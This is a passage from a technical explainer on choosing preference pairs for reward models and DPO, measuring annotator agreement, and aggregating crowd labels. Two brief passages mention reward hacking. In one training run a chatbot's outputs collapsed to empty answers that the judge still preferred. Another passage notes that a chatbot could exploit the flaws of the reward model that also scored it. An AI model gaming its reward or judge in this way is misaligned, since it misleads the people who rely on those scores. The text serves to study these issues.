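Pair one is the better choice for training a reward model. The newspaper doesn't know which answer people will prefer, so either label would change the scores. For pair two, it is already about 95% sure, so the expected label would teach the reward model almost nothing. But pair two can be better for DPO, because the chatbot learns from a good answer next to a bad one, and the annotator is unlikely to pick the wrong one. The newspaper might not even need an annotator for pair two.

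The large-gap rule is also sensitive to $k$. With ranges of two standard deviations, pair one's best case rises to $\sigma(4)=0.98$ and pair two's rises only to $\sigma(3.4)=0.97$, so both rules would pick pair one.

### A guarantee for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal and G-optimal designs waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the score difference in one pair is somewhere between 0.2 and 3.8, and in another it is between −0.3 and 0.5. The range from 0.2 to 3.8 is much wider, but it doesn't include zero, so the better answer is known. Their simpler method picks the pair with the largest value of

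$$D-|\hat{d}|,$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the estimated difference and $D$ is half the width of the range. This is how far the range must shrink before it excludes zero. It comes to −0.2 for the wide range and 0.3 for the narrow one. In the earlier example it is 0.5 for pair one and −2.8 for pair two, so this method also picks pair one.

They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee on label complexity, which is the number of labels needed. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it finds the better answer in every pair. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to

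$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^{\top}\theta^*)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that goes to each pair and $\theta^*$ is the true reward model. The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about a pair, and the bottom is the square of its true score difference. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case, whereas this one promises fewer labels when the problem is easier. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any method. Their main term matches it apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the largest true score difference.

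In theory, the simpler method can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a score difference of 1 except for one near-tie with a difference of $\varepsilon$. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly gives every pair as many labels as the near-tie needs, so it takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to settle them all. The simpler method takes about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

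The theory assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, that scores are a linear function of fixed features, and that no two answers are truly tied. The statistical analysis also doesn't hold for labels that influenced later questions, so the algorithm with the theoretical guarantee needs all its main questions answered a second time at the end, which would be odd to ask of the same annotators.

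Zhao and Jun tested the simpler method on stored human choices from a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. Over 50 runs, its reward models predicted held-out choices more accurately than those from random selection and four other methods. D-optimal design started well but then improved slowly. Always picking the pair with the smallest estimated difference started poorly but then improved quickly.

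### The case for large gaps

Melikidze and colleagues tested the opposite preference on a much larger scale in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave about 60,000 prompts to 30 open models from 12 families, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 answers. A large language model scored both from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness, and the answer with the higher average counted as the better one. The researchers used these comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

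| Rule | Average scores of preferred and rejected answers | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 and 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty | 3.67 and 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Thompson sampling | 4.86 and 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Large gap, random draws | 4.75 and 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large gap, best case | 4.71 and 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, no judge | 4.55 and 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

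The DPO gain is the average improvement on four benchmarks, where the untrained chatbot scored 0.506. The reward-model gain is on a separate benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the DPO gain and 0.02 in the reward-model gain as significant.

Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with others that were nearly as good, so DPO had little to learn from the comparisons. The widest-uncertainty rule mostly chose small, erratic models. Its pairs were no worse than random ones for training the reward model but much worse for DPO, as the worked example would suggest.

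DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the large-gap rules beat DPO on 60,000 random ones. The claim of matching other methods with as little as one-sixth of the data comes from this result. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset.

The DPO result looks solid. Much of the gain comes from one of the four benchmarks, in which a model judges the answers, but without it the two large-gap rules still average 0.083 and 0.067, against 0.036 for random pairs. Five repeat runs of each rule gave average DPO gains of 0.114 and 0.101. The reward-model result is weaker, because the same repeats averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the single random run. Melikidze and colleagues also tuned the active rules on the benchmarks they report, while random selection had no settings to tune.

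The method in the last row of the table always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family, and treats the larger model's answer as the better one. It needs no labels, yet it did best with DPO. However, it failed badly for the reward model and lost much of its advantage with two alternatives to DPO.

### The case for random pairs

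In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (April 2026) reached a much less encouraging result. They studied online DPO, in which the chatbot being trained writes the answers and replaces them with new ones as it learns. Their active method first picks the prompts where the chatbot's answers have the highest entropy, then picks the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in the chatbot's own DPO scores. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

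Active selection did not consistently outperform random selection. With GPT-5 as the judge, the largest chatbot beat its starting version 54.7% of the time after training on random pairs and 49.0% after active selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter model won 85.1% of the time with random pairs and 66.4% with active selection. Active selection did better in some other combinations of model and judge. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs.

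Active selection's most useful effect was that it sometimes prevented collapse. In one harmlessness run, all 16 answers sampled from Gemma-2B were empty by step 500, and the judge still preferred them to the original chatbot's answers more than 70% of the time. With random pairs, this model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another, while with active selection it barely changed. But there were only three runs per setting, so one collapse can produce such an average. On the instruction-following prompts, active selection also had collapses, including in one setting where random selection had none.

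### Why the results differ

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | One from each of 30 models | Several from the chatbot in training |
| Selection rule | Largest plausible gap within each prompt, according to a separate reward model | Prompts with high entropy, then the largest gap according to the chatbot |
| Training | DPO on a finished dataset | DPO on new answers as the chatbot changes |
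| Measure | Benchmark scores | Win rate against the starting chatbot, with benchmarks as a check |

The candidate pool is probably the biggest reason. A large-gap rule can work only if some of the answers are bad, and one chatbot's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. Melikidze and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. When they used only the 15 largest models, their results were much worse, but the five largest and five smallest together did nearly as well as all 30.

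Both rules favor large gaps, so that alone can't explain the difference, but they use scores from different models. When a chatbot's own scores show a large gap, it may already have learned that comparison. The separate reward model in ActiveUltraFeedback also had an advantage, because it was built on a frozen reward model already trained on other preference data. A newspaper working in a language or subject that no such model covers might save less.

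Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, offer evidence that the rule matters even when the chatbot writes its own answers. Their method looks at how a comparison would change the chatbot's parameters $\theta$, and picks the pair with the largest

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta r(x,y_1)-\nabla_\theta r(x,y_2)\big\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

The matrix $V$ summarises the pairs already chosen, so a pair scores highly if it would change the chatbot in a way that those pairs wouldn't. Each round selected 50 of 3,000 pairs. Across three models and two tasks, summarising posts and answering long questions, the method generally produced chatbots with higher average rewards than random selection. An older method that relies partly on the gap in the chatbot's own scores did worse than random selection on one model. However, the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the finished chatbots, so a chatbot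 that had learned to exploit the reward model's flaws would also have scored well.

The training method and the measure also matter. Random pairs did much better with the two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, though only on large datasets. In the harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini, active selection led to lower win rates but slightly higher benchmark accuracy on all three models, so using the other measure would have reversed the conclusion. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time across both set-ups, so apart from the evidence on the pool, these explanations are plausible but untested.

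### Choosing the question first

Comparing answers may not be worthwhile for some prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) generate five answers to each prompt, use a reward model to predict the probability that one answer beats the other in every pair, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. The variance is low for "Are you an AI assistant?" because all the answers are much the same, and high for "How to hack a computer?" because some answers are refusals and others give help. The researchers prove that DPO training on a prompt with a low variance can change a chatbot only slightly.

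Choosing prompts by variance had a modest measured benefit. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance won 36.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, after a correction for length, while one trained on a random half won 34.9%. Choosing by variance also beat choosing the prompts with the largest gap in score between any two answers, by about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points on the same measure. A large gap may come from one odd score, whereas the variance uses the scores of all five answers.

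Training on only the top 10% of prompts gave a win rate of 37.0% without the correction, against 36.4% for the full dataset. The comparison didn't include a random 10%, so it doesn't show whether the selection method helped or most of the data was simply redundant. The labels in this experiment come from UltraFeedback, a dataset that a language model scored, though Guo and colleagues describe them as human.

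### What changes with human annotators

ActiveUltraFeedback and "Random Is Hard to Beat" both used models as judges, so neither tests human annotators. In one check, the ActiveUltraFeedback judge agreed with human choices only 63% of the time. Zhao and Jun come closest to a human test because their data contains choices made by people, but their method chose from existing labels instead of asking people for new ones. None of these five studies measured how long people take to judge the selected pairs or how often they disagree about them.

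Near-ties could take many votes to settle. If one answer leads by 0.2 points, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 55% of people will prefer it. The newspaper would need votes from about 160 people for the majority to pick the right answer 90% of the time. And if readers are split because they want different things, a narrow majority may not be worth finding. Pairs with large gaps should be quicker to judge, and the judgments should be more reliable. The labellers who worked on InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is what Bradley-Terry predicts if every pair has a gap of about 1.65 points. Pair two, with a gap of 3, would be easier to judge than a pair with that gap.

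The newspaper could run a small test. For each of 1,000 reader questions, it could generate answers with several large and small models, then have annotators compare two pairs of answers, one chosen at random and one from models that differ greatly in size. As in the trial with comments, the software should shuffle the pairs and record how long each comparison takes. The newspaper would then train one copy of the chatbot on each set, and a third copy on pairs labeled by assuming the larger model's answer is better. Other people would compare the three chatbots' answers to new questions. Reliably detecting a 55 to 45 preference between two chatbots takes about 800 comparisons. If the copy trained without human labels does as well as the others, the newspaper can save its annotators for questions where it can't guess which answer is better.

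## Measuring agreement and combining several people's answers

Whether annotators label comments or compare chatbot answers, the newspaper will often have several judgments on the same item, and they won't always match. It has to measure how much its annotators agree, then combine their judgments into one label.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments, and each marks ten of them as hostile:

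| | B: hostile | B: not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| A: hostile | 4 | 6 |
| A: not hostile | 6 | 84 |

They give the same label to 88 comments, so their raw agreement is 88%. But two people who each picked ten comments at random would also agree on most of them. Both would choose "hostile" for 1% of comments (0.1 × 0.1) and "not hostile" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% in total. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

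$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.33,$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. So the annotators achieved only a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is 0.12. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 will differ, which is 0.181, so alpha is 0.34. Alpha and kappa are only approximately equal for two annotators who label everything, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, treats them as equivalent. The gap widens when one annotator uses a label more often than the other. If A marks ten comments as hostile and B marks the same ten plus 20 others, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38, because kappa includes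 B's lower threshold in its calculation of chance agreement, while alpha counts it as disagreement.

Alpha's main advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the comments. On a rating scale, it can also count close scores as a smaller disagreement than distant ones. With squared differences, scores of 1 and 5 count as 16 times as much disagreement as scores of 4 and 5.

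Both coefficients can be low when a category is rare, even when raw agreement is high. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts with fewer than 14% positive labels, where raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rare categories. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question only 11.8% of the time, and the same answers gave a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85. For the 100 comments above, AC1 is also 0.85.

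A simpler figure is more useful to the newspaper than whichever one looks better. When one annotator marks a comment as hostile, the other does so only 40% of the time. AC1 is high mainly because the annotators agree about harmless comments, which the newspaper cares less about.

Kappa can also vary widely from sample to sample. If B had marked one more of A's ten comments as hostile, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.41. The 95% confidence interval around 0.33 runs from about 0.04 to 0.62, and even 1,000 comments in the same proportions would narrow it only to between 0.24 and 0.43. Researchers often label ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial", but James notes that there is no general agreement on the thresholds.

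### What agreement can't show

Two workers who make their mistakes independently agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions if each is right 90% of the time, and also if each is wrong 90% of the time. Agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, and it can't reveal a shared mistake, like that of the annotators from earlier who all equate swearing with hostility. Showing that labels are valid requires other evidence, such as trusted answers or a close reading of difficult cases.

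Labels can still be useful when the agreement coefficient is low. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for individual annotators' grades was 0.57, below the usual standard for reliable data, but the study used panel averages, which had a reliability of 0.80. If the newspaper plans to combine three answers, it should also measure how reliable the combined answer is.

### Counting votes

Suppose each worker is right 70% of the time and they all make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

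$$0.7^3+3(0.7^2)(0.3)=0.784.$$

With five workers, the majority vote's accuracy rises to 83.7%. A fourth worker doesn't improve accuracy if the newspaper breaks ties at random, because a fourth vote can only create a tie or enlarge the majority. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, voting among three workers lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

Shared mistakes greatly reduce the benefit of combining answers. Suppose one comment in five contains sarcasm that every worker misreads, and each worker labels 87.5% of the rest correctly. Each worker is still right 70% of the time overall.

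| Workers | Independent mistakes | Everyone wrong about the same fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |

The newspaper can't get past 80% accuracy by adding more workers, but the shared mistakes make its agreement figures look better. Any two workers agree on 82.5% of comments, compared with 58% when their mistakes are independent.

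### Weighing votes

Majority voting also treats every worker as equally good. Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time marks a comment as hostile, and two workers who are each right 60% of the time disagree. The majority says it isn't hostile. But if hostile and harmless comments are equally common, the odds that it is hostile are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}=4,$$

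or a probability of 0.8. In general, a worker with accuracy $a$ should get a weight of $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. The 90% worker's vote is worth more than five votes from 60% workers, and someone who guesses gets no weight at all.

The result also depends on the starting odds. In a random sample where only 2% of comments are hostile, the same three votes give a probability of about 0.08 that the comment is hostile. The calculation also assumes that the workers judge independently. If the two weaker workers copy each other, their votes should count as one, and the probability at equal starting odds rises to 0.86.

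However, a single accuracy figure can't describe every worker. As with the screening test, a worker who marks every comment as harmless can score 98%, so the newspaper needs separate figures for how often each worker recognises a hostile comment and how often they wrongly flag a harmless one. A table of these rates is called a confusion matrix.

### Dawid and Skene's two steps

If the newspaper had the right answers, it could easily work out each worker's error rates, and if it had the error rates, it could work out the most likely answers. Usually it has neither. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records. Their solution is to start with a guess and alternate between two steps:

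1. Treat the current probabilities as the truth, and estimate each worker's confusion matrix and how common each category is.
2. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each category for every item.

Let $w_{ik}$ be the probability that item $i$ belongs to category $k$, and let $y_{ij}$ be worker $j$'s answer. The first step estimates how often worker $j$ answers $l$ when the truth is $k$:

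$$\theta^{(j)}_{kl}=\frac{\sum_i w_{ik}\,\mathbb{1}[y_{ij}=l]}{\sum_i w_{ik}}.$$

The second step multiplies the chances of all the answers that the item received:

$$w_{ik}\propto \pi_k\prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the average of $w_{ik}$ over all items. The method as a whole is an example of expectation-maximisation, or EM. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

For example, three workers, Ada, Ben and Cara, might each label the same six comments. The first guess for each comment is the share of workers who marked it as hostile.

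| Comment | Ada | Ben | Cara | Share of votes | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hostile | hostile | hostile | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 | hostile | hostile | fine | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 3 | fine | fine | hostile | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 4 | fine | fine | fine | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 5 | fine | fine | hostile | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 6 | hostile | fine | fine | 0.33 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

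The vote shares add up to 2.67 hostile comments. The three that Ada marked as hostile account for 2.00 of these, so the first estimate is that she recognises 75% of hostile comments. The same calculation gives the other rates:

| Worker | Hostile comments marked hostile | Harmless comments marked hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 75% | 30% |
| Ben | 63% | 10% |
| Cara | 63% | 40% |

For comment 2, the second step multiplies the estimated share of hostile comments (0.44) by the chances of getting these three answers if the comment is hostile: 0.44 × 0.75 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.078. The same product for a harmless comment is 0.56 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.010. The probability that comment 2 is hostile is therefore 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.010) = 0.89. Comments 3 and 6 started with the same vote share, but their probabilities now differ because Cara's "hostile" counts for less than Ada's.

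Dawid and Skene's method estimates each worker's rates of missed positives and false alarms separately, which can make the combined labels much more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated workers who missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, majority voting and a vote weighted by each worker's overall reliability both recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%.

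### How it fails

Six comments are far too few to support the software's final estimates in this example. In the last column, reached after about a dozen rounds, comment 6 has a more than 99% chance of being hostile, although two of the three workers said it was fine. The software also estimates that Ada never makes a mistake, that Ben misses a third of hostile comments, and that Cara marks harmless comments as hostile more often than she does hostile ones.

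Real datasets can be nearly as sparse. In Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players label how words in a text refer to people and things, half the players labelled 13 items or fewer. With four categories, each confusion matrix has 12 separate numbers to estimate.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that, for two categories, the answers alone are enough to fit the model only if there are at least three informative annotators. Two annotators can produce four combinations of answers, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each annotator and the share of positive items. With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. Even then, EM may stop at a solution that isn't the best one, so it's worth running it from several starting guesses. It can also swap the labels,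 making every good annotator look bad. A few gold items in each category are usually enough to catch this.

Correlated mistakes are harder to fix. When two workers make the same mistakes, the method raises its estimates of both workers' accuracy because they agree, which gives their next shared mistake more weight. Suppose three language models are each right 80% of the time and all answer "yes". The probability that "yes" is correct is 0.98 if the models are independent, but only 0.80 if they always give the same answer.

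Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that this can go wrong even when the estimates of each judge's accuracy are exactly right. In one of their cases, every judge is better than chance, but a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of mistakes however many judges it adds. They also tested six language models on three tasks:

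| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Model of which judges vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is the comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is the summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Weighting the judges helped a little, and accounting for their correlations helped much more. But accounting for correlations requires estimating a number for every pair of judges in each category, which is feasible with six language models that label everything but not with hundreds of crowdworkers who rarely see the same comments. The test is also not direct evidence about people, though crowdworkers who misread the same instruction would make correlated errors too.

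### MACE and models of difficulty

One response to sparse data is to estimate less about each worker. In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) assume that a worker either knows the right answer and gives it, or ignores the question and answers from habit. If $\theta_j$ is the chance that worker $j$ is trying and $\xi_{jl}$ is how often they choose answer $l$ when they aren't, then

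$$P(y_{ij}=l\mid \text{truth}=k)=\theta_j\,\mathbb{1}[l=k]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}.$$

With four categories, MACE uses four numbers per worker instead of the 12 in a confusion matrix. With two categories, both use two, so MACE saves nothing on the newspaper's yes-or-no question. It also can't represent a careful worker who tends to confuse two particular categories. It starts by assuming that every category is equally common, which is a poor fit for a random sample of comments.

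MACE is good at identifying weak workers. On three of the tasks from Snow and colleagues' 2008 study, the trust scores from its better version correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. The correlation between a worker's accuracy and their average kappa with the others was lower, at 0.70 on the sentence task, 0.80 on the ordering of events and only 0.13 on the meanings of "president", where nearly every answer was the same.

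Other models estimate how hard each item is. One of them, GLAD, takes the chance that worker $j$ labels item $i$ correctly to be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the worker's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains. A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with $\beta=1$ and 60% of the time on one with $\beta=0.2$. This is fairer to workers who happen to get difficult comments. But it treats the vegan joke as a hard question with a right answer, when it may only be a case of label variation.

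Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, compared these approaches on four datasets. The methods performed about equally well on two of them, but on the other two their accuracy differed:

| Method | Sentence task | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90% | 88% |
| One confusion matrix shared by all workers | 89% | 87% |
| Dawid and Skene | 92% | 94% |
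| Dawid and Skene, with workers pulled towards the average | 93% | 89% |
| MACE | 93% | 93% |
| Item difficulty only | 89% | data too sparse |
| Worker ability and item difficulty | 93% | data too sparse |

Modelling helped only when it included the workers, not just the items. Pulling the estimates for workers with few labels towards the average is normally sensible. It gave better predictions of workers' other answers on the small "president" dataset, where the plain version of Dawid and Skene did worst. It worked badly on Phrase Detectives, probably because the game had a few expert players and many much weaker ones, so the average described neither group.

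The confusion matrices also help explain how individual workers answer. The seven known spammers in Phrase Detectives had a median accuracy of 55%, which could be mistaken for that of honest but unskilled workers. But one self-confessed spammer gave the most common answer at least 92% of the time, whatever the true category. Those answers therefore had almost no effect on the final labels and didn't need to be removed.

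If the newspaper collects three labels per comment from workers who each label only a handful, it should probably stay with majority voting. MACE or Dawid and Skene become worthwhile once most workers have labelled dozens of comments, including several hostile ones. None of these methods is ideal for scores. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's method treats each rating as a separate category, so it may never do better than a simple average when quality lies on a continuous scale, however many items there are.

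### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Most of these methods return a probability that each label is correct. The newspaper could use these probabilities to send doubtful comments to an editor, but only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels with a probability of 0.8 are correct. A soft label of 0.8 is different because it doesn't assume that one answer is correct.

Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, measured calibration on 39 datasets with human labels. They grouped labels by probability and calculated the average gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. They then tried temperature scaling, replacing each probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$ and using items with trusted answers to choose $T$.

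| Method | Direction of error | Average gap | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Underconfident | 12.0 points | 10.6 |
| Dawid and Skene | Overconfident | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | Overconfident | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| CrowdFM, a neural network trained on synthetic crowds | Overconfident | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Vote shares understate the chance that the majority is right. If five independent workers are each right 70% of the time and split four to one, the majority is right 93% of the time, but its share of the vote is 80%. With thousands of such workers, the share would settle near 70% even though the majority would almost certainly be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the number of workers grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the average worker is always right.

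The overconfidence of the other methods is less well explained. The exact probability is perfectly calibrated if the model of the workers is correct. But the software has to estimate the workers' error rates, and the workers may share mistakes. Either problem can push probabilities towards 0 or 1, as happened with comment 6.

With $T=2$, a probability of 0.99 for one of two labels becomes 0.91. Temperature scaling doesn't change which label is most likely, so it can't correct a wrong answer, but it can stop the newspaper from trusting that answer too much. Averaging the probabilities from majority voting and from Dawid and Skene before scaling reduced the gap for vote shares further, to 8.5 points, but was slightly worse than scaling alone for the overconfident methods. Before the newspaper uses its own probabilities to skip human review, it should check them against a few hundred gold comments.

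### AURA and its AI annotators

Dawid and Skene's equations can also be applied to annotators that are AI models. *Label Curation Using Agentic AI* (Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AURA that does this. Three to seven models label each image or video separately, and the software then alternates between the two steps above. One dataset also has an artificial annotator that is right 60% of the time.

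| Dataset | Items | Categories | Majority vote | AURA | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 (actions in videos) | 1,000 | 60 | 92.4% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| ImageNet-ReaL (objects) | 4,271 | 50 | 78.6% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 1,000 | 101 | 76.9% | 82.7% | 90.8% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 1,018 | 17 | 85.8% | 91.5% | 87.6% |

AURA beat majority voting every time, and by the most when a good model had to outvote bad ones. When Ghosh and colleagues combined one strong model with the weakest in the video task, majority voting's accuracy fell sharply, while AURA's fell much less.

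The AURA paper also says that its method beats every individual annotator, but its results for Food-101 contradict this. On that dataset, Qwen3-VL alone was right eight percentage points more often than AURA's combined labels. This may be because Food-101 has 101 categories, so each model's confusion matrix has 10,100 numbers to estimate from 1,000 answers. AURA correctly ranked Qwen3-VL first, with an estimated reliability of 90.5%, so using only the top-ranked model would have given better labels.

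AURA's reliability estimates were generally within a few points of the models' true accuracy, but on ImageNet-ReaL they were too high for all four models, and by 7 to 12 points for three of them. GPT-4o's estimate was 88% and its accuracy was 81%, while GPT-4.1 Mini's figures were 87% and 76%. One would expect this if the models made the same mistakes, though Ghosh and colleagues didn't test that explanation. A team that relied on these estimates instead of checking some gold items would overestimate its annotators' accuracy.

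### Dropping workers until alpha reaches 0.6

Some teams use these tools to decide whose answers to delete. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers judge how long a tweet's author would stay in the city they posted it from. They collected five answers per tweet and discarded about 30% of the answers for failed checks or random clicking. In each batch, they also used MACE to find the least trustworthy worker, deleted all of that worker's answers and recalculated alpha, repeating this until alpha reached at least 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, with an average of 2.5 answers left per tweet.

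Dropping the workers who agree least with the others can produce a good alpha from almost any data. Alpha for Ada, Ben and Cara's answers on the six comments is 0.15. Without Cara's answers it rises to 0.69, though nothing else has changed. Dropping her improved the dataset if she was clicking at random but made it worse if she was the only one who understood the sarcasm, and alpha rises by the same amount either way. Hovy and colleagues warned in 2013 that removing such workers always raises agreement and has no natural stopping point. They designed MACE to give less reliable workers less weight without discarding anyone.

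Alpha normally helps predict whether a similar group of workers, given the same instructions, would produce similar labels. It no longer does after this kind of filtering, because the workers were chosen partly for agreeing with each other, and the alpha of 0.68 measures agreement only among them. Reaching 0.6 isn't a finding, since an alpha of at least 0.6 was the condition for stopping.

Yu and colleagues' data show that alpha does not guarantee correct labels. They also had language models label the tweets, and the filtered human labels matched the models' labels on only about 36% of them. For another 32%, people answered that the tweet's author would leave within a day, while the models answered that the author would stay for more than 30 days. Yu and colleagues attributed 266 of 353 such conflicts to workers judging the specific place in the tweet, such as a church, instead of the city.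 Many workers had apparently misread the question in the same way, which raises alpha, and the filter may have removed some workers who read it correctly.

Removing difficult items has a similar effect. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier project in which kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. The team then kept only the sentences that most annotators agreed on, settled the remaining disagreements by discussion, and reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67.

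The newspaper can still remove workers who fail gold items or click through in seconds, because that evidence doesn't depend on whether they agree with other workers. It should report alpha with and without the removed workers' answers, and say how many workers it removed. To measure how well the remaining workers agree, it should have them label new comments and calculate alpha on those answers, without removing anyone else.

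## Dividing the budget between new items, repeat labels and annotators

A second or third annotator's answer improves a comment's label, but the money could have paid for a first label on another comment. Suppose the newspaper has $300 to spend at 10 cents a label. It can label 3,000 comments once, 1,000 comments three times or 600 comments five times.

### What decides the split

Learning theory gives a rough exchange rate. If mistakes are random, the two categories are about equally common and the classifier copes well with noise, then $n$ labels with an accuracy of $q$ are worth about

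$$n(2q-1)^2$$

perfect labels. Coin flips are worth nothing. For $300, the rule gives:

| Split | Label accuracy, workers right 70% of the time | Worth in perfect labels | Label accuracy, workers right 90% of the time | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 comments once | 70% | 480 | 90% | 1,920 |
| 1,000 comments three times | 78% | 323 | 97% | 891 |
| 600 comments five times | 84% | 272 | 99% | 580 |

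Labeling new comments is better in both cases, and by this rule it would be better at any accuracy above chance. The majority vote of three labels on one comment is worth at most 75% as much as three labels on three different comments. Repeat labels therefore make sense only if the rule's assumptions fail, or if they are justified by costs and uses that the rule ignores.

Some models fit individual mistakes instead of averaging them out, so they need cleaner labels. The pool may also be small. If the newspaper had only 1,000 comments, it would run out of new ones to label after spending $100.

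Repeat labels can be the better use of the budget when items also cost money. If each comment cost 30 cents to prepare, $300 would pay for 750 comments labelled once, 500 labelled three times or 375 labelled five times. With workers who are right 70% of the time, these would be worth 120, 161 and 170 perfect labels. In practice, comments cost almost nothing to prepare, but a medical scan can cost far more than its label.

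Labels used for evaluation need to be more accurate than labels used for training. A flawless classifier would score only 70% against test labels that are right 70% of the time, and the newspaper couldn't tell whether the classifier or the labels were wrong.

Rare categories make this worse. Among 1,000 random comments with 20 hostile ones, a worker who is right 90% of the time will mark about 18 hostile comments and 98 harmless ones as hostile. Asking two more people about those 116 comments costs $23.20, and a majority vote then leaves about 18 hostile comments and 19 harmless ones marked as hostile. Asking two more people about all 1,000 would cost $200 and leave 19 hostile and 27 harmless ones. The cheaper method misses two of the 20 hostile comments on average, compared with fewer than one when all 1,000 are labelled three times.

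### When a second label beats a new item

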